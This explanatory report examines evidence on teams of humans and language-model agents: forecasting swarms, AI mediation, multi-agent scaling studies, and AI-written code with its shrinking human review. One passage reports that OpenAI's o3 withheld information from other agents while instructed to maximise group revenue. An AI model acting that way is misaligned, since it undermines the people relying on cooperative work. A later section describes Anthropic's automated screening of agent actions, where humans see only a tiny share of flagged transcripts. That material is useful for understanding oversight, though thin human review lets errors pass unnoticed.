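The paper emphasises the 78%, but the groups got 34 of all 59 games right, about two more than the odds implied. Schumann and colleagues suggest betting against the low-confidence forecasts, which they think reflect a bias towards favourites. They may be right, but the 13 correct out of 32 such forecasts could also be bad luck, and only new games could show which.

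In the 2026 study, groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted basketball games against the point spread, a handicap that bookmakers set so that either side of the bet is about equally likely to win. Excluding six games that were too close to call, the groups got 31 of 50 right, or 62%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The 43 people who each predicted at least 12 games averaged 52% on their own, and the groups did better than 36 of them.

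Rosenberg and colleagues then drop the 12 games with the least conversation, which raises the groups' accuracy to 68%. They compare this with 54.8% for the prediction market Polymarket, but that figure covers all 50 games. Across all 50, the groups got about four more games right than Polymarket. Unanimous AI's *We've Been Busy* says the groups beat Polymarket "by a statistically significant margin", but the paper's own p-value for the comparison of accuracy is 0.062, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even with the 12 games excluded.

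Every participant made a private prediction before each discussion, but the researchers don't report a majority vote of those predictions. Such a vote, from the same people on the same games, would have been an easy way to find out whether the conversation helped.

### Agents that add facts

Unanimous AI has also built "contributor" agents, which, unlike surrogates, look things up and share what they find in the discussion. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, tested one called Scout in separate rooms of four or five baseball fans. They randomly assigned Scout to half the rooms for each question, then swapped the rooms with and without it for the next, which makes this the company's best-controlled study.

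Rooms with Scout picked the winning team 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for rooms without it, a difference that wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.050). Rooms with Scout were right 41.2% of the time about whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, compared with 44.9% for rooms without it. Schumann and colleagues suggest that Scout helps only people who already understand the task. But the difference in Scout's effect between the two kinds of question wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.059). The test was also smaller than the 58 forecasts of winners in each condition suggest, because several rooms predicted the same game and the forecasts covered only about 17 games.

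Most participants (77%) thought their group had made its smartest forecasts with Scout. But Scout could search the web, and the researchers didn't ask it to make any forecasts by itself, so it might have done as well without the fans.

### Brainstorming in groups of 75

Three researchers from Carnegie Mellon University worked with the company on *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*. Two groups of 75 people each spent 12 minutes inventing new uses for traffic cones and another 12 on toilet plungers. Each group did one task in a single chat room and the other in 15 linked subgroups of five, and the second group used the two formats in the opposite order from the first.

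Of the 147 people who filled in the survey afterwards, 75% preferred the linked groups, and over 80% felt more heard in them. This is good evidence that people dislike being in a single chat room with 74 others. Participants were asked which method produced better answers, but no independent judges rated the answers, so the study doesn't show that linking the groups improved them. It also didn't test 15 small groups without links, which people might have liked just as much.

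### Does a larger linked group do better?

None of these studies tests linked groups of different sizes on the same task. Both the number of people and the task differ from one study to the next.

| Task | People in the linked group | Pooled answers for comparison? | Model alone for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball winners | about 24 | no | no |
| Basketball games | 25 to 30 | no | no |
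| Fantasy football | 25 to 30 | yes | no |
| Raven's matrices | about 35 | simulated | no |
| Gumballs | 241 | yes | one estimate |

We therefore can't tell whether 241 people would have done better than 24 on any of them. A better experiment would give the same questions to linked groups of 5, 25 and 125 people, switch the relays on for some groups and off for others, and compare their answers with those from a vote and from a model working alone. Unanimous AI already has the software to do this.

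All of these studies have authors from Unanimous AI, so none is an independent replication. The Carnegie Mellon co-authors provide some outside scrutiny, but the company has an interest in the results. That doesn't make the results false, but with samples this small, whether a result looks impressive can depend on which games are left out.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Every participant writes to one AI mediator, rather than joining one of many linked small chats. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the system's two language models, one that drafts possible group statements from people's written opinions and one that predicts which statements participants will endorse. Participants then criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

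More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. *Habermolt* (2026) says the system outperformed human mediators in a large British study. Human mediators are a harder comparison than a crowded chat room, but the comparison measures whether people like a statement, not whether it is correct. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If they all share a mistake, the system could repeat it in a well-written statement.

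Later critics have mostly questioned the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines "common ground" more modestly, as claims that people accept for the sake of the conversation without necessarily believing them. It treats the machine's statements as proposals that participants can reject.

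The Habermas Machine also still requires much work from its participants. A model can process thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* points out that people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save that time by replacing the conversation between people with one between models.

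## Experiments that vary the number of language models

Much of the overhead in a hybrid network comes from people, who take minutes to read and answer what a language model can handle in seconds. Teams made only of models don't have that delay, so experiments on them show how much overhead remains without it. These teams are also cheap enough to run that researchers can give the same tasks to hundreds of differently organised ones.

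Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran an unusually thorough comparison of this kind. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 under a blunter title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs together.
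- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work, checks what comes back and merges it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other.

The independent team isn't a test of pooling, because the final step doesn't vote on the answers or even compare them.

Kim and colleagues tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and, according to the paper, the same average budget of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

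| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

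The 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise of 28 percentage points. In the crafting game, even the best team did much worse than a single agent, and the independent team scored 17.0%, which was 70% lower than the single agent's score. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues use records of what the agents did to explain the contrast. To craft a diorite wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. But the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. In the financial example, a single agent searched for news about a merger, then for company filings, then through other sources one at a time, without covering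 enough of them. A centralised team assigned one agent to the news and regulations, one to the filings and one to the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

This explanation is convincing, but it came after the results. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score, and the scores for financial analysis (0.41) and the crafting game (0.42) are almost identical. The scores also depend partly on how badly the teams did, so a manager couldn't use them to predict whether a new task will divide well. Liang's novel decisions present the same difficulty, because nobody can yet count them before the work starts.

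### What the overhead consists of

The best-known figures from the study are for coordination overhead, which the researchers calculated from turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
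| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

An overhead of 285% therefore means that a centralised team took nearly four times as many turns as one agent. The team didn't necessarily take nearly four times as long, because agents can take some turns simultaneously and turns differ in length.

It's also doubtful that the budgets were equal. With equal budgets, success per token would be proportional to the success rate. But Kim and colleagues report that a single agent achieved five times as much success per thousand tokens as a hybrid team, although their success rates were nearly the same. The hybrid team must therefore have used almost five times as many tokens. If so, the results are worse for teams than they look, because the extra computation didn't improve performance on average.

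Another widely repeated figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research site, describe this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The paper itself defines it as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the agents' records. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and a single agent at 53.4%, so the teams failed 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

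The orchestrator seems to help with some kinds of mistake. Agents failed to use a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones. Having both an orchestrator and free conversation apparently gave the agents in hybrid teams more ways to confuse each other.

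### The 45% rule

According to the study's most practical result, a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 combinations. The threshold depends on two of the terms that include team size, a benefit of 0.040 and a penalty of 0.236 multiplied by the single agent's success rate. The two cancel when

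P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. Kim and colleagues convert a P of 0.17 to a success rate of about 45%.

The estimate of the threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the estimate of the penalty were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below average to two-thirds above. The penalty is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) after a correction for having only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because a related term, the single agent's success rate, survives that correction. But that term only shows that teams tend to do well on the tasks that a single agent does well on, which would be true even without a threshold.

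The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, or 94%. These came from the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, with only 20 tasks each, so each score had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The same combinations also helped to set the coefficients in the current version of the equation. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) simulated tests of the same size. They found that if the rule were true, it would get about 74% of the predictions right on average, and would reach 15 out of 16 only 4% of the time. With no real effect, the average would be 60%. The 94% record was therefore probably lucky, whether or not the rule is true.

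Small samples can also produce an apparent threshold. Suppose a single agent and a team can each solve half of the tasks of some kind. If the single agent happens to solve 12 out of 20, the team will probably look worse, and if it solves only eight, the team will probably look better. Teams then seem to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, although the two systems are equally good. Yang and Shi avoid this in their main test by estimating each model's ability from different tasks.

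The full equation explains only about 37% of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measurements add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the full equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back. But when they tried three newer models on web research, it wrongly picked the hybrid team every time.

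| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

These results fit the 45% rule better than they fit the equation, since GPT-5.2, which did best of the three models when working alone, gained least from working in a team. The averages for the older models fit the rule less well. A decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already scored 62.9%, and teams hardly helped on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues sensibly call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

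### One agent with the same budget

A team usually makes more calls to a model than a single agent does, so it may do better simply because it computes more. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that with equal budgets a single agent should have the advantage. Suppose one agent reads ten documents and sends a summary to another, which answers the question. The summary comes from the documents, so it can't contain more information about the answer than they do. In symbols,

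I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where Y is the correct answer, C is everything the first agent has, M is its message, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent could always write the same summary and answer from it, so with perfect use of its information it would do at least as well as the team.

Real models overlook facts in the middle of long documents and get distracted by irrelevant ones, so a team might do better if one agent filters the material for another. By this argument, teams should catch up when the material is long or messy.

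Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four models from 2025 or earlier. With only 100 tokens for thinking, most teams did better than the single agent, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debate and 34.2% for a team that split the question into parallel parts. Across the larger budgets, the single agent was either best or statistically tied with the best. Teams scored higher in some individual cases, such as one set of questions on which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0% with a debate and 60.0% alone. However, Google's software doesn't enforce thinking budgets exactly, and teams produced more visible reasoning than a single agent with the same nominal budget.

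Yang and Shi set a strict limit on tokens and used tasks closer to ordinary work. In about 7,950 conversations, either a single agent or a team of three helped simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

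Even with that allowance, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points across the 12 combinations in the main analysis. The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

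Yang and Shi disclose a serious design flaw in the team, though. Its orchestrator had no access to the list of database tools, so it sometimes ordered the database agent to use tools that didn't exist. Only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. A repair raised that to 72% in a very small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with it. A competent engineer would presumably have fixed the flaw before putting the team to work, so the 28-point loss is a poor estimate of how much coordination must reduce performance. It does show how much performance can suffer when one agent plans the work and only another has the list of available tools.

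Two other comparisons favour a single agent. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* is a benchmark of decisions for a simulated Mars rover. Splitting terrain, risk and other subjects among agents took much more time and many more tokens than using one agent, without improving accuracy. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

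### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Teams of the weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. Decentralised teams of the stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, peaked earlier, and its centralised teams gained little beyond five. A formula fitted to the study's averages gives the number of turns for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

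The number of turns therefore grows almost as fast as the number of pairs. For ten agents, slightly more than the study tested, the formula gives 157 turns, or 22 times as many as a single agent took. If those agents really had to share 4,800 tokens, each turn would have about 30, enough for a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens to reason once a team exceeds three or four agents. That is hard to reconcile with their result that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

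*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents developing applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest at a similar team size. They fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while total tokens kept growing. These counts don't show whether eight agents build a better application than three, or build it sooner.

Making a team much larger may also add few new points of view. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compared simulations with 100 and 500 agents. In an existing system, the additional 400 agents raised a score for realism from 81.8% to 82.0%, while a score for behavioural diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. The paper attributes the loss of diversity to repeated summarising, which made the agents more alike. An alternative system that preserved more of each agent's state gained 2.4 points of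 realism and lost less diversity. These agents were imitating a population rather than solving a problem, but the result resembles the effect of correlated errors in pooling, where a hundred similar contributors may be worth only two or three independent ones.

Researchers have also tried to get more variety by mixing models. In 13 tests on web research, Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models, or models from different companies. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. The researchers attribute that gain mostly to the stronger member. One mixture of Anthropic's models scored 42%, but the paper gives two different scores for the strong team, so the mixture was either 10 points better or one point worse. At least on these tasks, the case for mixing models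 is weaker for a working team than for a vote.

### When agents don't share what they know

Limited budgets don't explain all of the loss in teams. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found large losses even when agents could send unlimited messages without penalty. Ten copies of a model played a game in which each held some of 100 pieces of information. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what, and agents kept a copy of any piece they gave away. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

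A simple program that asked for every missing piece and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%, while its more capable o3 completed only 17%. Across eight models, general ability barely correlated with performance (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

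To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for the agents, o3 reached 95% of the program's total, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information, and its written reasoning often supported that conclusion. It is less clear whether o3-mini was withholding information too. It reached only 17% when software made the requests, but it had answered 95% of requests in ordinary games. It may have been unable to handle so many automatic requests, rather than unwilling to cooperate.

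Explicit instructions to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that held information back. Kotalwar and colleagues similarly found that larger teams of simulated coworkers did better once they had agreed who was responsible for what. Teams of agents may therefore need explicit rules, even ones that seem obvious.

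### Where more models help

The financial tasks are the clearest case for a team, since an agent can read a company's filings without waiting for another to finish reading the news. More generally, *MoCo* (2026), a software toolkit for combining language models, reports results on 25 datasets covering reasoning, programming, safety and other subjects. Most of its methods beat a model working alone in an average of 61% of cases, a much better record than Yang and Shi's team had, and the best improved results by up to 25.8%.

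The kind of task probably explains some of the difference. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier enthusiasm for large teams came mainly from results on short questions that a model can answer in one step. On a set of small programming problems, performance rose steadily with team size and reached 89% with five agents. Each agent could attempt the whole problem, and a vote could discard a wrong attempt. In a long task, an early mistake changes what the other agents see and do, so there may be no independent attempts to vote on.

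Speed is the other reason to use a team, but these experiments give little evidence that teams finish sooner. A rough calculation from Kim and colleagues' figures suggests that a decentralised team would be slower than a single agent. If every turn took equally long and the team's three members worked continuously in parallel, their 26.1 turns would take as long as 8.7 turns in sequence, compared with the single agent's 7.2. The independent team would need only 3.8, but it was much less accurate. A team could still be faster if its turns were shorter, so settling the question would require timing the teams.

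Token counts are a poor measure of running time, because runs that use fewer tokens can take longer. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the runs with a single agent used nearly twice as many tokens on average, yet the runs with several agents took longest. This doesn't show that teams are slower, because the two groups had different tasks.

It's hard to say how much of this applies to the strongest current models. Kim and colleagues' main results come from models no newer than 2025, and Yang and Shi's October 2026 study used smaller models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Kim and Liu wrote in January 2026 that smarter models would increase the need for teams if the teams were well designed. The title of the journal article suggests the opposite. Both could be right, because better models might need less help with tasks they can already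 do but also become able to divide up tasks that no single agent can finish.

### What carries over to people

How a task divides almost certainly matters for people too, because the effect comes from the task. Three people crafting one diorite wall would get in each other's way, just as three agents did. People probably also need somebody to check the parts before merging them.

The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to networks that include people, because a person's turn can take much longer than an agent's. A decentralised team of three agents took about 19 more turns than one agent. Taken in sequence, those turns would add about three minutes at ten seconds each, but more than an hour and a half if each required a person to spend five minutes reading and replying. A network could keep the agents' fast exchanges away from its human members, but they would then have to rely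 on a summary.

The 45% rule is even less safe to apply. It concerns adding more copies of the same kind of system, often with no extra budget, whereas a new person brings their own time. People also bring information that isn't in the model's documents, which removes the main premise of Tran and Kiela's argument. For example, a nurse who knows that a patient has stopped taking a drug, when nobody has recorded it, can tell the model something it couldn't work out from the file.

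Simulated people can't reliably fill this gap. Yang and Shi cite an experiment in which replacing the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, even though the agent itself was unchanged. In one case, changing the simulated customer also moved their own team from a tie to a 10-point gain. If switching between simulated customers can change results this much, switching to a real customer could change them too.

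## Networks at work in companies and on public platforms

Companies already run networks of people and models on real projects for months at a time. Software companies are the easiest to study because their systems record every change to the code, along with who proposed it, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it. These records include much of what short experiments miss, such as repairs made weeks later. But companies rarely assign AI access at random, so it's hard to tell what the AI caused. The records also measure the quantity of work much better than its quality.

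Most programming teams share their work through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the main version. Reviewing them is a large part of a team's coordination overhead.

### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company didn't limit its developers' use of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of those developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

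The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, which would have raised 21.2 pull requests to about 31. The rest of the increase came from other changes at the company during that time.

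Even that estimate is uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In another of their analyses, developers reached about 1.5 times their old output after three months with AI and twice their old output after nine. But productive developers also accumulate AI use faster, so some of that growth may reflect their productivity rather than an effect of AI.

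Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. The average developer was active on only one more day a month. But the longer changes may partly reflect wordier code, and the researchers couldn't measure how much the additional code accomplished.

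The larger change was in who checked the work.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewers responded mainly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. Since both the total and the unreviewed share rose, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold.

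This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts for busy reviewers. The queue for careful review also got longer. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

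None of this did visible harm. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% earlier, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were busier afterwards, but no more likely to be fixing bugs than adding features. These results are only weakly reassuring. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because lenient reviewers merge more, and a security hole or code that nobody understands may not cause trouble for years.

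He and colleagues treat the company as close to a best case because it had generous budgets and many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

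### Review on public projects

Public projects show some of the same reduction in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no signs of AI, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For the most heavily automated developers, whom the paper calls fleet operators, it fell below 30%.

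But the 8-point gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it has more to do with who submits the changes than with reviewers treating AI code differently. Fleet operators already had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests could be detected. Agents therefore can't explain the whole difference between 80% and 30%, though they may explain the later fall from 50%.

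*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Two-thirds of them came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and these got through faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. This is odd because newcomers' work would normally need more checking. The changes may have been small and safe, or reviewers may have had no time for them.

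When people do review AI-written code, the review seems to take slightly longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code that people wrote. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, only more comments and a longer wait. Either way, the extra effort per change is modest, and the number of changes is a much bigger burden.

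### Why releases grew less than code

A merged change may not benefit anyone outside the company. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because, in a same-week comparison, developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

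The tools came in three generations: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task by themselves. The figures below are for developers who used all three.

| What was counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
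| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 corresponds to the 180% increase in coding activity that MIT Sloan and others have reported, and the 1.3 corresponds to the 30% increase in finished versions of software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much it helps to have more of one without the other depends on the elasticity of substitution. At zero, additional code is useless without additional effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. If code and effort count equally at a single stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

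Y = ((C⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, C is code and H is human effort, all measured relative to their starting levels. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the ceiling is a general feature of the model, much like the one in Amdahl's law.

Human reviewers can't be responsible for the steepest fall, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, because developers normally commit their code before they ask anyone to review it. The fall may happen because AI uses more lines to do the same thing, or because developers throw much of its code away.

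Review is a better explanation for the later fall, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, review became slower and less thorough, and reviewers let nearly all of the additional work through. Another possible explanation is that teams that publish a new version every month kept doing so and put more into each one, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Somebody also has to decide what is worth building and whether it's ready, and AI may not have made those decisions much faster. Demirer and colleagues infer the importance of human effort from the pattern of the falls, which doesn't distinguish time spent reviewing from time spent planning.

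Some of the constraint may lie with customers. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be bad, or good but undiscovered, and faster review wouldn't help in either case.

These results are limited because they exclude software that companies build for internal use and because developers chose when to adopt AI. Still, adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends before adoption, and coding tools without AI showed no such effect under the same study design.

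### A million lines in eleven days

Coordination took unusually little time and money in one large project in 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its co-founder, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He used Claude to rewrite all of Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, he ran about 50 automated workflows, the job took 11 days, and the computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year.

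The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran 64 agents, 16 in each of four separate copies of the code. He barred them from running slow commands, including Rust's standard build tool. The agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every commit got two adversarial reviews, in which the reviewer tries to find fault. At first none of the code would compile (turn into a working program). Claude then spent 12 hours fixing about 1,600 compiler errors. Writing the code and getting it to compile therefore took less than a quarter of the 11 days.

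By his own account, quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output for problems and telling Claude to change the procedure when something went wrong. So he mostly corrected the process that produced the code rather than individual lines of code.

He had little choice, because reading the million lines of new code at an assumed 500 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If a person had needed to read everything, review would have taken up nearly all of the time saved.

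This was unnecessary partly because the agents could learn almost everything about what the new program should do from the old one, so they rarely needed to ask Sumner or one another. In Liang's terms, very few of the decisions were novel. Bun also had a test suite that made about a million separate checks and didn't depend on the programming language, so it could check both versions. Each agent could translate its own files, and the compiler and the tests would catch many of the places where the pieces didn't fit.

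Most projects have neither advantage. Somebody designing a new product, for example, has no old version to copy. The 11 days also don't include the years of work that people had already put into Bun's code and tests. Tests can't show whether anyone will understand the new code well enough to change it later. Sumner guessed that a team would have needed a year, and his employer sells the tool.

The new version of Bun does seem to work, however. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that millions of computers are running the new version. Anthropic also says that individual developers there migrated ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within a month. The method therefore seems to work for copying programs in general, at least when there are good tests.

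### What the laboratories say about their own research

The companies that build the models use them more heavily than almost anyone else. Research is harder to divide than a software port because there is no finished answer to copy. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

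Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That was the share in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude reached AL3 or above for more than 90% of the work, but it didn't reach AL5 in anything the company measured.

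The number therefore describes how Anthropic divides its work and doesn't mean research goes 26% faster. Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic also gave figures showing how little of this activity people see. About 30,000 agents were working at a time on its main internal platform. Software screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people received about 50 of those. This is an extreme version of what happened to code review at the company with the doubling target, though Anthropic set up its filter deliberately.

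OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

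Whether this is good news depends on how long the interventions took, which OpenAI doesn't report. If a researcher makes three ten-minute corrections on a six-hour task, the agent still saves most of the day. If each correction requires an hour of reading to work out what the agent did, half the saving is gone. The figure also covers only tasks that another AI system judged successful. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and failures, which people will have spent time on too.

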